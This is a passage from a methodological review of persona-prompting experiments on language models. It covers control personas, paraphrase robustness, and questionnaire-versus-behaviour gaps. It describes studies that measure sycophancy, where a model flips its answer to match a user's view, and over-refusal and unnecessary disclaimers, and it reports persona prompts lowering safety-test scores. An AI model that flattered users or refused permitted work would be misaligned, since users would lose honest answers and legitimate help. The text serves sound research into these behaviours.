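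The best single control is probably a person with irrelevant characteristics, described at the same length and in the same grammar as the trait persona. For Bose's "warm, cooperative" character who values group harmony, a matching control might be "tall, left-handed, and drinks tea with milk every morning". Even this description could imply someone British, so it would be safer to average over several such controls.

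A trait sentence can lose most of its effect in a long prompt. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed or added one line in full personal profiles. In models not yet trained to follow instructions, the change had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect that the same kind of attribute had on its own. The researchers note that their test can't separate the influence of the other details in the profile from that of the prompt's length or the line's position. Any comparison of a one-line persona with a page-long biography has the same problem.

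### Thirty versions of the default assistant

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, made an early attempt to separate the effects of personas from the effects of wording. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 162 personas such as "lawyer" and "person with fascism ideology", and tested them on factual knowledge, social bias and attitudes. They also ran the models with no persona and with 30 control personas, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it by GPT-4. They assumed that any differences among the 30 controls would come from the models' sensitivity to wording.

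Results varied more across the 162 personas than across the controls for every model and dataset, and the controls tended to cluster around the no-persona score. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.56 percentage points higher with its best persona ("asexual person") than with its worst ("person with fascism ideology"). Averaged over datasets, the gap was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4. A gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of conditions, and there were more than five times as many personas as controls. The models are also long out of date.

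The control makes it unlikely that the personas had no more effect than small changes to the default prompt. But it can't measure how much wording matters for the other personas, because all 30 controls describe roughly the assistant the model already is, and rewording may matter more for characters further from it.

The study's results hint that rewording a persona can change a model's behavior even when the meaning stays much the same. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 conditions by social bias, averaged across models, with the least biased first. "Gay person" and "homosexual person" came 24th and 29th, but "black person" came 79th and "African American person" 174th. The last two phrases aren't exact synonyms, and ranks can exaggerate small differences in score. The paper also reports very different refusal rates for personas that mean the same thing. A stronger control would therefore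 include paraphrases of every persona, at both ends of the trait as well as the neutral one.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested irrelevant attributes directly. Nine open-weight models worked through 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The irrelevant personas were 12 names, such as Yumi and Gustavo, and six favourite colours. Neither kind should affect whether a model can do algebra. If *M*(*p*, *T*) is the accuracy of persona *p* on task *T* and ∅ stands for no persona, the paper's robustness score is

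min*ₚ* [*M*(*p*, *T*) − *M*(∅, *T*)].

The score therefore reflects whichever name or colour gave the worst result. The score differed significantly from zero on 14 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of attribute, and some drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Choosing the worst case inflates these figures. Suppose names and colours have no effect, but each test finds a significant drop 2.5 percent of the time by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such drop would be 1 − 0.975¹² = 26 percent for the 12 names and 1 − 0.975⁶ = 14 percent for the six colours. The real tests share their questions and their baseline, so the true chances are probably lower. Still, the 14 percent at the bottom of the reported range, which comes from a small model with the colour personas, could be mostly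 chance, while the 59 percent at the top is too high for that.

Because the score takes the worst case, a positive effect means that every name or every colour did better than no persona. This happened on 3 to 14 percent of tasks, depending on the model, and choosing the worst case can't explain it. We would expect this pattern if the mere presence of a persona changes the result, as it seems to have done with Bose's refusals. However, in a regression across all models and tasks, irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on average. So if a trait persona lowers accuracy about as much as a name does, the drop is not evidence about the trait.

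Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of irrelevant attributes with prompts. One prompt told the model that these attributes shouldn't affect the quality of its answers. Another had the model answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. Both helped the models with about 70 billion parameters but hurt smaller ones. Revising an earlier answer also tended to weaken differences that should exist, such as those between levels of education. Researchers are probably better off measuring the effect of an irrelevant persona than telling the model to ignore it. These tasks all have correct answers, so a name could have a larger or smaller effect on a choice such as how much money to share.

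### Opinions about pizza and traits set to medium

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, used irrelevant opinions as a baseline. Their method runs a model with two prompts and blends the two sets of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. In the simpler of two versions, the blend is

*P*′ = λ*P*(trait prompt) + (1 − λ)*P*(control prompt).

The control prompts contain statements such as "You believe that pineapple belongs on pizza." When the researchers raised λ, the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire moved towards the intended trait scores. The trait prompts and the control prompts both attribute something to the model, so this change depends less on the presence of a persona than it would if the control were an empty prompt.

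However, some of the 15 control statements may not be neutral. A person who thinks new recipes taste better than old ones and likes history documentaries sounds fairly high in openness. A preference for working in the morning fits the usual picture of a conscientious person. Favourite colours can have the same problem. Ren and colleagues found that a user's appetite for risk changed which colour of phone case models chose, so a love of bright red might also make a persona bolder. A researcher can check for this by giving the neutral personas the trait questionnaire and comparing their scores.

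Yeh and colleagues used no neutral prompt in their dictator game, where a player decides how much of $100 to share with a coworker. They blended descriptions of the two ends of a trait from HEXACO, a six-trait model that includes honesty-humility. The amount shared correlated .74 with the setting for honesty-humility, .49 with agreeableness and about zero with emotionality, which resembles the pattern in people. They varied the prompts by shuffling the sentences. This controls only for sentence order, and every version of the high honesty-humility prompt still included the rule "You never take advantage of others".

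A prompt that sets a trait to medium is a third level of the trait, so it can't stand in for a persona without trait content. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, told models to be neither high nor low on a trait, which moved the models' questionnaire scores towards 3 out of 5. They point out that this changes the baseline, because models don't start in the middle. For example, asking Llama 4 for medium agreeableness raised its accuracy on the misconceptions test by 9.2 percentage points. A medium prompt is still useful for checking whether an effect grows steadily from low to high.

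### Predicting persona effects under new wording

A neutral persona doesn't show whether the trait persona owes its effect to one odd phrase. For that, researchers have to reword the prompt and see how much of the effect carries over. Zhou and colleagues did this on a large scale with 57 attributes, ranging from risk tolerance to wheelchair use, and questions that offered two answers, A and B. They didn't count answers. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each one and converted these into log-odds,

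*z* = log *p*(A) − log *p*(B).

The effect of an attribute on a question is the difference in *z* between two of its values, such as high and low risk tolerance. If the model gives A a probability of 80 percent with high risk tolerance and 50 percent with low, then *z* is 1.39 and 0, and the effect is 1.39. A rise from 80 to 94 percent is about the same size on this scale, so an effect doesn't look small just because the model already leaned towards one answer.

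The study mainly examines how later training changes these effects. Each model has a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Let *x* be an effect in the base version and *y* the same effect in the trained one. The gain *g* is the multiplier for which *y* ≈ *gx*. There could be a single gain for all effects, which the paper calls shared scaling, or a separate gain for each attribute and type of task. With separate gains, training might double the effect of risk tolerance on decisions, for instance, and halve the effect of gender on opinions.

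The researchers learned separate gains with the original wording and tested them on new wording in two ways:

- Reuse keeps the old gains and adjusts their overall strength with one number.
- Relearning fits all the gains again on 181 questions with the new wording.

They scored both on 45 other questions. Leaving out some balancing weights, the score is

*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)²/Σ*y*²,

where *ŷ* is the predicted effect. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0.

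Relearning beat reuse in all six pairs of models, by 0.81 to 3.91 points, where a point is 0.01 in *Q*². When Zhou and colleagues added two adjustable numbers to reuse, one for the average gain and one for the differences between gains, relearning was significantly better in only three pairs. The improvements were also modest. In another comparison in the same study, a 3.1-point improvement reduced one model's typical prediction error by about 4 percent.

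### Why similar gains can predict badly

When both the wording and the examples in the prompt changed, the new gains had correlations of .97 to .99 with the gains from the original wording. Subtracting the average gain from each set lowered the correlations to between .15 and .63.

The first measure is high mainly because all the gains share a large common component. Suppose there are only two attributes, with gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new. Without subtracting the mean, the correlation is

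(1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1)/(1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.98/2.02 = .98.

The average gain is 1 in both cases. Subtracting it leaves (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which have a correlation of −1. The wording has reversed which attribute has the larger gain, but the original measure barely reflects this. If both base effects equal 1, the old gains predict worse than the average gain does, with a mean squared error of almost 0.04 even at their best overall strength, compared with 0.01. In the real data the correlations stayed positive, so the patterns were related, though only loosely in some models.

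If two versions of an agreeable persona both raise sharing, helping and forgiving by around 40 percentage points, their effects will look very similar without centring, even if one version affects sharing most and the other affects forgiving most. To claim that the persona acts the same way under both wordings, researchers need the centred comparison or, better, a prediction test on new questions.

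### One model, two wordings

Zhou and colleagues also ran a test closer to most persona experiments, which involve only a finished model. It leaves out the base version and measures how well effects found with the original wording predict effects with the new wording in the same model. The table gives *Q*² for three predictions: the original effects unchanged, multiplied by one number, and with a separate gain for each attribute and type of task.

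| Model | Unchanged | One multiplier | Separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | .685 | .715 | .749 |
| OLMo 3 | .703 | .703 | .750 |
| Qwen2.5 | .730 | .792 | .814 |
| Qwen3 | .279 | .810 | .826 |
| Qwen3.5 | .751 | .762 | .779 |
| Tülu 3 | .806 | .816 | .839 |

In five of the six models, the effects under the original wording predicted those under the new wording fairly well without any adjustment. In Qwen3 they did not, but a single multiplier raised its score from .279 to .810, so the new wording mainly changed how strong its effects were. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute significantly improved on the unadjusted effects in all six models and on the single multiplier in four. Even then, between 16 and 25 percent of the squared effects remained unexplained. Some of the effect of rewording seems to be specific to individual questions, so no attribute-level adjustment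 can capture it.

The new wording also changed the model's role. The original prompt gives a persona and a situation and asks "Which option would you choose?" The new one describes a respondent in the third person and asks for that respondent's selection. This resembles the switch from customer to expert in Gui and Toubia's pricing study, so the drop might have come from the change of role. Zhou and colleagues tested this in two models by comparing prompts that kept the role with prompts that changed it, and found no advantage in keeping it.

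Other changes did less damage. The old gains still helped in four of the six pairs when only the examples in the prompt changed, and they carried over between five countries named in the prompt. The evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from invented questions untested on people. Researchers using much larger models shouldn't assume the same numbers, but should expect to check each new wording. A few questions are not enough for this check, because with eight per attribute, relearning the gains without any safeguard against overfitting did worse in every setting than reusing the old ones.

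### A careless test-taker and three kinds of trader

The conscientiousness prompts that Fitz and colleagues used are a good test of whether very large effects are safe from such problems. The low-conscientiousness prompt describes the model as "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", lists seven other such qualities, and includes an instruction to respond in a way that matches the description. In the three models whose results the paper discusses, this lowered scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. General knowledge also dropped substantially.

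An effect that large is unlikely to depend on the punctuation, but it could still depend on the wording, and Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on a single style of prompt. A simple test would be to split the ten adjectives into two lists of five and check whether each list has a similar effect.

Even if the two results matched, the model could simply be following the description, because a lazy, negligent and careless person does badly on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy also dropped on one of the safety tests, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A lower score on that test makes the model look less dangerous, if anything, so the drop fits poor test-taking better than a loss of moral restraint.

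Another result is harder to explain by a stable disposition. When the researchers combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 points on a test of everyday morality but less than 3 on general knowledge. If carelessness had caused the earlier drop in knowledge, adding hostility and anxiety shouldn't have undone it. Perhaps the adjectives for carelessness had less influence when they were only a third of the description.

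*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares personas with rewordings of the same persona. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, traded Apple or Tesla shares over 102 trading days. Each day the model received prices, news, company filings and the result of its last decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. It acted either without a persona or as an investor who was overconfident, loss-averse (disliking losses more than they like equal gains) or herding (following the crowd).

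To measure how distinct the personas are, the researchers divided the average distance between runs with different personas by the average distance between runs with the same persona. For actions, the distance between two runs is the share of days on which their actions differ. If runs with different personas differ on 60 percent of days on average, and runs with the same persona differ on 20 percent, the ratio is 3.

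Rewording the personas is a harder test than repeating runs with identical text, because repeated runs show only random variation and not the effect of word choice. The paper reports that differences between personas were generally larger than differences between equivalent descriptions of the same persona, which is good evidence that chance wording didn't cause them. The comparison with no persona also showed systematic changes.

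However, the ratio can be high even when the trading isn't sensible. If one persona buys every day and another holds every day, the distance within each persona is zero and the ratio is enormous, though neither responds to the market. Wang and colleagues found that some of the stable differences came from models that had settled into a similarly narrow pattern. The ratio would be higher for such a persona than for a careful investor whose decisions vary with the news.

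### What paraphrases have in common

Stability across paraphrases also can't exclude leakage. Overconfident investors are known to trade too much, and *THEATRON* checks its overconfident persona by whether it buys or sells more often than a model without a persona. Suppose a description of such an investor includes the instruction to "trade excessively". Every paraphrase that keeps those two words will discourage the model from holding, so a stable effect will show only that the model responds consistently to the same clue.

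Replacing the two words helps less than it seems to. "Buys and sells far more often than most investors" drops the original phrase but includes the names of two of the three actions. "Seldom leaves a position alone" avoids all three names, but the model can still infer from it what to do.

A simple formula shows why more paraphrases don't solve the problem. Let the effect measured with paraphrase *k* be

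*dₖ* = *T* + *L* + *wₖ*,

where *T* is the contribution of the trait, *L* that of the clue shared by all paraphrases, and *wₖ* an accident of wording that averages zero. The mean over many paraphrases approaches *T* + *L*. With a hundred paraphrases the estimate becomes very precise, but it is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Checking more strictly that the paraphrases are equivalent makes this worse, because a paraphrase that dropped the advice to trade a lot would fail the check.

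The clue has to vary, so a researcher needs two families of descriptions. One mentions frequent trading in different ways. The other describes overconfidence without mentioning trading, for example "You are sure that your judgement is better than other people's" or "You rarely wonder whether you might be wrong." If both families describe equally overconfident people, the difference between their averages estimates how much the clue contributes. The spread within each family shows how much the exact wording matters, and a statistical model can estimate both from the same data.

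The researcher also needs to check that the descriptions convey equal overconfidence, because descriptions of a trait can differ in strength or meaning. "Careless" and "easy-going" could both describe someone low in conscientiousness, but few people would expect the same exam results from the two. If an effect disappears when "easy-going" replaces "careless", it may be because the trait itself has changed. Before the experiment, human raters who don't know the hypothesis could score each description on the trait, and the researcher could then match the families on those scores.

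Even a description from the second family suggests what to do in a trading game, because a person who is sure of their own judgement will probably act on it. If the persona has a broader effect than that one inference, the same description should also make the model underestimate how long a report will take to write, or choose to hike without a map.

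## From personality questionnaires to behaviour on held-out tasks

Before testing a persona on held-out tasks, researchers usually check that the model has taken on the trait. The standard check is a personality questionnaire, which the model fills in with the persona prompt still in its input. The score nearly always moves in the intended direction, but this is weak evidence of a trait because many questionnaire items paraphrase the prompt.

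| Phrase in the persona prompt | Questionnaire item | How a model could answer without a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" | "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" | Match the shared word |
| "extremely kind, extremely honest" | "Is sometimes rude to others" | Reject the opposite |
| "agreeable, cooperative, empathetic" | "has a forgiving nature" | Recognise another description of the same trait |

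The first and third phrases come from *The Personality Illusion*, and the items come from different versions of the Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire. The second phrase comes from *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, in which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) told their chatbots to rate the items based on the personality descriptions they had been given, an instruction that makes the questionnaire close to a reading-comprehension test.

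Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how much these clues matter, using eight open-weight models without personas. They rewrote all 84 items of two questionnaires to make the trait or value harder to recognise. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the original Big Five items, an item's trait explained 49 percent of the variance in the models' answers. After the rewrite, it explained 24 percent. Grouping the items at random would explain about 9 percent. The drop was smaller and less certain on the other questionnaire, which measures values such as benevolence and power.

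Part of the consistency that looks like a stable personality comes from the model recognising what each questionnaire item is about. Reworded items would test a persona better, but they would still only measure how the model describes itself.

### Two traits and two tasks

*The Personality Illusion* tested the models' behaviour after the questionnaire. Its persona experiment used 12 models trained to follow instructions, six with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and six much larger, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. There were two personas, one agreeable and one high in self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and work towards a goal. The prompts for the self-regulation persona used words such as "disciplined", "goal-oriented" and "focused".

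The researchers wrote each persona using three templates, with three sets of adjectives for each. The opening section described two of the templates. The third is the most forceful and instructs the model to adopt the identity and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The comparison condition used an empty system prompt or a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant".

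For the agreeable persona, the behavioural task measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. The model first answered yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then saw the dilemma again, this time with a user who preferred the opposite answer "because I think this is the more ethical choice". The score was the share of answers that changed to match the user's.

With the self-regulation persona, the model played a version of the Columbia Card Task, a standard measure of risk-taking. It chose in advance how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Each good card earned points, while a bad card deducted points and ended the game. Neither persona mentions the number of cards or what to do when a user disagrees, although "agreeable" is close enough to "agree" to be a concern.

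Both personas showed up clearly in the questionnaire answers. In the headline result, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95 (p < .001), while the coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03 (p = 0.67). Across the three templates, however, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from about −0.05 to 0.32, and its significance from non-significant to p < .001, so at least one way of writing the persona had a detectable effect. The risk-taking coefficient ranged from −0.14 to 0.20 and was never significant. The lay summary published with the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious than the headline result, describing personas as having a "much weaker effect" on a model's behaviour than on its self-reports.

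### What the coefficients mean

The regression runs in an unusual direction. Instead of predicting behaviour from the persona, it predicts from the behaviour whether a run had a persona:

log[*P*(persona)/*P*(default)] = α + β*x* + controls,

where *x* is the sycophancy score in standard deviations and the controls include the model and the temperature. If β is 0.03, a run that is one standard deviation more sycophantic has 3 percent higher odds of having had the agreeable persona. For self-reported agreeableness, the odds rise by a factor of e^3.95, or about 52.

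Predicting the persona from behaviour, instead of behaviour from the persona, does little harm to the test, because if a persona changes average behaviour, behaviour also helps predict the persona. But the coefficient doesn't measure how many more answers changed, which most readers would want to know. The test can also miss a persona that makes some runs more sycophantic and others less, if the average stays the same.

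The two coefficients aren't on comparable scales either. A logistic coefficient can grow without limit when a score separates two groups almost perfectly, so coefficients of 3.95 and 0.03 don't show that the persona affected self-reports 130 times as much as behaviour. The self-report regression also included six traits, while the behavioural one had a single predictor.

The self-regulation persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation itself (2.2 to 2.9). This is unsurprising, since "disciplined" and "organized" are standard descriptions of a conscientious person. The persona also had a negative coefficient for agreeableness, which the paper interprets as a drop in agreeableness. But because the analysis includes all six traits at once, each coefficient compares runs with the same scores on the other five. The agreeableness coefficient could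 therefore be negative even if average agreeableness didn't fall.

### How large an effect to expect

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect of the size we expect. In their follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that correlations between human traits and single behaviours rarely exceed .20. At that strength, two people one standard deviation apart in agreeableness would differ, on average, by only about 0.2 standard deviations in a behaviour such as giving way to someone's opinion.

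In Sakai and colleagues' data, models without a persona average about 4.25 for agreeableness on a scale with a maximum of 5, so an agreeable persona can raise that average by at most 1.04 human standard deviations. If other models start at a similar level and traits work as they do in people, the persona should shift sycophancy by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. For small effects, β is about equal to that shift, so β should also be around 0.2.

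A coefficient of 0.03 with a p-value of 0.67 implies a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.11 to 0.17. This interval narrowly excludes 0.2, but the range across templates reaches 0.32. The comparison is rough because the spread between model runs is not the same as the spread between people, and repeated runs of 12 models carry less information than the same number of independent subjects. The results are strong evidence against a large effect of the agreeable persona, but only weak evidence against one as large as that seen in people.

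Pooling the models can also hide effects. In a separate analysis without personas, the researchers related self-reported agreeableness to sycophancy. The coefficient was −10.46 for the small models and 6.61 for the large ones, both significant, but only 0.91 for all models together. If personas also affect small and large models in opposite directions, the pooled regression would show little or no effect.

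### Whether the tasks measure the traits

The card task has a best answer, because the prompt tells the model to maximise its points. Suppose 31 cards are worth 20 points each and one bad card costs 250. After *k* good cards, the expected gain from turning another is

[20(31 − *k*) − 250]/(32 − *k*),

which is positive up to *k* = 18. The best plan is therefore to turn over 19 cards. In the human literature that the paper cites, self-regulation goes with less risk-taking. But a disciplined, goal-oriented player should aim for 19, which means more cards for a model that would otherwise turn over 10 and fewer for one that would turn over 25. The average might not change even if the persona worked perfectly.

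A different problem with the sycophancy task is that some answers change by chance. If a model says yes to a dilemma with probability *p*, two independent answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 1 percent when *p* is .995, but 50 percent when *p* is .5. A second round that repeats the question without the user's opinion would show how often answers change by chance.

A small independent replication suggests that this matters. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker gave the same kind of test, with 52 dilemmas, to two small models that reason at length before answering. Some dilemmas had a flip rate of 100 percent and others of zero. The dilemmas with high flip rates were those on which the model had already answered inconsistently before hearing any opinion. The choice of dilemma alone predicted flips almost as well as the first attempt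 to predict them from the model's internal activations.

haliseker didn't induce a persona but did correlate self-reported agreeableness with sycophancy, and found about −.02 in both models. The model that described itself as more agreeable (3.55 against 3.31) also gave way less often, in 11.9 percent of cases against 31.2. With two models, though, that comparison could easily have gone the other way.

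A more basic problem is that models' self-reports poorly predict their behaviour without a persona, according to *The Personality Illusion*. The paper correlated the two for six traits and five tasks, adding measures of stereotyping and two kinds of honesty. About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the direction expected from studies of people, where guessing would give 50 percent.

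But the runs of each model differed only in temperature, random seed and a generic system prompt. Questionnaire scores predict people's behaviour because people differ from one another. Repeated runs of one model, as in Sakai and colleagues' questionnaires, are more like one person's retests, and a slightly higher score on the fifth attempt gives no reason to expect bolder play in a separate card game. A perfectly stable trait wouldn't vary between runs, so it couldn't correlate with anything. The 24 percent is well above the 5 percent expected by chance, so something links questionnaire scores to behaviour, perhaps an effect of temperature or the system prompt that the controls didn't fully remove.

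The persona experiment avoids this problem because the persona is meant to create the variation. Its weakness is that it compares each persona only with the default assistant, never with an opposite persona.

Without a persona, the larger models' associations went in the human direction somewhat more often. The share was 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the 82 percent was clearly above chance. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models. haliseker's replication covers only very small models, so we don't know how a current frontier model would do.

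### Asking about the behaviour itself

The follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues tests whether broad traits were the problem. It compares Big Five questions with questions about whether someone intends to do one particular thing, which are based on the theory of planned behaviour. In people, such intentions correlate at about .47 with later behaviour. A Big Five item might describe someone as cautious, while the corresponding intention item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

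The study covered 11 models and four tasks, with about 54 runs for each combination. In one version, the model answered the questions and did the task in a single conversation, and in another it did so in separate conversations. A third version also used separate conversations but gave the model 30 character descriptions, chosen for variety in background, occupation and personality. The table gives the correlation between answers to the intention or attitude questions and behaviour.

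| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

The collapse for sycophancy points to a flaw in persona experiments that give the questionnaire and then the task in one conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a way of behaving tends to adopt it, so the questionnaire itself acted as a prompt. If a model has just rated itself as kind and forgiving fifteen times, its own answers act as a second persona prompt during the task.

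The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of model and task combinations. They didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it, and the link became weaker in the two that had it. Qwen3 235B, the best performer in *The Personality Illusion*, may be one of the nine. In the follow-up, the link for "Qwen 235B" fell from .72 in the same conversation to −.14 in separate ones.

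Big Five scores predicted behaviour poorly even within one conversation. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Small samples don't explain this, because even with 54 runs a true correlation of .20 would reach significance about 30 percent of the time. If traits worked in these models as they do in people, around 27 of the 88 correlations should have been significant. However, these runs differed in sampling settings and system prompts, not in persona. The study used personas only with the intention questions, so it doesn't show whether a Big Five score predicts behaviour once a persona has changed the score.

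The success of the intention questions is also only weak evidence about traits, because the questions name the action being measured. Asking a model about flipping cards carefully and then counting the cards it flips tests whether it does what it has just said it would do. This is useful for predicting a known behaviour, but the correlation could come from the same overlap of words that makes persona prompts hard to interpret. Stated intentions generally either matched behaviour or were unrelated to it, except in the implicit-bias task, where models sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between social groups. There, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped sorting.

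### Conversations and human ratings

A persona might affect how a model talks more than it affects the model's choices in games and dilemmas. Zou and colleagues built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, with jobs such as travel planner or job interviewer. Each chatbot's prompt included five adjectives from one end of one Big Five trait, all preceded by "extremely". 500 people each talked to one chatbot and then rated its personality without seeing the prompt.

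Users noticed the chatbots' traits, especially agreeableness. On average, they rated the agreeable public-service chatbots 4.47 out of 5 on that trait and the disagreeable ones 2.07. In the job interviews, the averages were 4.20 and 1.57. Other traits were less noticeable. Social-support chatbots got almost the same conscientiousness rating whether the prompt set the trait high (3.93) or low (3.97), perhaps because a chat about someone's exam results gives little chance to be disorganised.

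This is evidence against the idea that personas change only what models say about themselves. Unlike *The Personality Illusion*, however, the experiment used extreme adjectives and compared opposite ends of the trait, both of which favour a large effect. Talking kindly is also closer to "extremely kind" than changing one's mind about a dilemma is, so these conversations only partly test whether the trait affects behaviour on other tasks.

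For agreeableness, the chatbots' self-reports correlated about .58 with users' ratings, and for every other trait the correlation was less than .5. Three questionnaires, by contrast, agreed with each other at .85 on average. A researcher who confirms a persona with three questionnaires therefore learns little more than from one, because all three rely on self-report, which Campbell and Fiske would count as a single method.

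Song and colleagues took a different approach to comparing questionnaires with generated text. They used 104 questions that people had really asked, mostly of chatbots or advice columns, each with five possible replies. Earlier work with 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular values and traits. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to each reply. One item linked to agreeableness asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and contains no word like "forgiving" that would reveal the trait.

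Two versions of the Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of .77. The correlation between a questionnaire and the replies was only .26 or .11, depending on the version. Long replies are less probable whatever they express, but the gap remained after adjusting for length. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies have some relation to the questionnaires.

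They also gave the models demographic personas, such as a young or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same pattern of change and 0 means no relation) was .60 on the longer values questionnaire and −.03 on the replies. The questionnaire shifts were also more than three times as large as the human differences, which fits the caricatures described earlier. However, demographic labels aren't trait adjectives, and a fixed list of replies can miss a change that would show in freely written text.

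The gap also appears with a questionnaire designed for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The average correlation between the models' answers and 151 people's ratings of their actual responses was .09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40. On responsiveness, self-reports agreed more with ratings by other language models (.53) than with human ratings (.18). A persona experiment that replaces the questionnaire with a language model judge may therefore share some of the questionnaire's bias.

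Contreras compared models with one another and gave none of them a persona. The result means that self-description is a poor guide to behaviour in general, but it does not show how much a persona can change self-description or behaviour.

### Designing the behavioural test

A questionnaire is still worth including, because a persona that doesn't even change the model's answers to reworded items has probably failed. But the held-out task should run in a new conversation that contains the persona but none of the questionnaire answers.

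The task needs a positive control, a condition that should change the behaviour if anything can. For the dilemmas, that could be the instruction "Change your answer whenever the user disagrees". If this instruction barely raises the share of changed answers, the task can't be used to show that a persona has no effect. If it raises the share a lot but the agreeable persona doesn't change it, a broken task is no longer a good explanation for the persona's lack of effect.

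Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations 80 percent of the time takes about 390 independent observations in each group. A thousand runs on ten dilemmas don't provide that many independent observations, because answers to the same dilemma resemble each other. Adding dilemmas therefore helps more than adding runs.

To claim that a persona has no effect, a researcher also has to name the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose that is 5 percentage points. An observed difference of 2 points with an interval from −1 to 5 is not significant, and the interval only just rules out effects larger than 5. If the interval runs from −6 to 10, the same difference is still not significant, but an effect large enough to matter remains possible.

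Even a convincing null result would apply only to that kind of prompt and task. AgentPersonaBench reports high adherence to personas in agent tasks, and training on text that expresses a personality may affect behaviour in ways that a prompt with three adjectives does not. Still, *The Personality Illusion* found much smaller effects than most experiments whose prompts named or implied which choice to make, as we would expect if many of the larger effects came from following the prompt.

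## Indirect cues in the prompt: biographies, sample statements and stories

Most of the persona prompts described so far state the trait in a few adjectives just before the task. Indirect induction instead gives the model a trait without naming it or the behaviour that the researcher will measure, so the model has to infer the trait. If such a persona still changes the model's choices, leaked wording and instruction-following become less likely explanations.

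The table ranks four kinds of indirect cues from most to least revealing. The examples are invented for an experiment in which an agreeable character decides how much money to share with a stranger.

| Cue | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A trait in a long biography | "She is warm and considerate", among hundreds of facts about her work, family and hobbies | That this fact matters here |
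| Statements the character agrees with | "Most people deserve a second chance." | The attitude behind the statement, and what it implies about money |
| Past choices in other domains | She drove a colleague to the airport at five in the morning | Why she did it, and whether the same motive applies to a stranger |
| An emotional story | A passer-by helps the narrator after a car crash | Nearly everything, since the story describes no character to play |

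The ranking is approximate, since a story about two travellers sharing their last coins would reveal the trait more clearly than most biographies. A biography that names the trait isn't strictly indirect, but the model still has to find the relevant fact without help. Less revealing cues also make it harder for the researcher to know which trait the model has inferred. For example, someone who drives a colleague to the airport at dawn could be agreeable, conscientious or motivated by a possible promotion.

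### From a vegan's profile to the shopping cart

*AgentPersonaBench* tests traits buried in long profiles. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits, defined broadly to include hobbies and coding habits. The researchers tested 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tasks use four interfaces: multiple-choice surveys, chats, websites and desktop applications.

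To build a task, the researchers choose a trait and a contrasting value that should lead to a different choice. They draw a complete profile with that trait from a collection of a million and put it in the system prompt, where the trait appears among hundreds of other attributes. The model then gets an everyday errand that doesn't mention the trait.

In one example, the model plays a vegan choosing a meal. The survey version has three questions, each offering two plant-based and two meat dishes, such as chickpea curry and beef lasagne. The model passes only if it picks a plant-based dish every time. In the chat version, the model asks an AI assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant follows a script to tempt it with animal products ("just one salmon night?"). A second language model reads the conversation and decides whether the vegan kept refusing.

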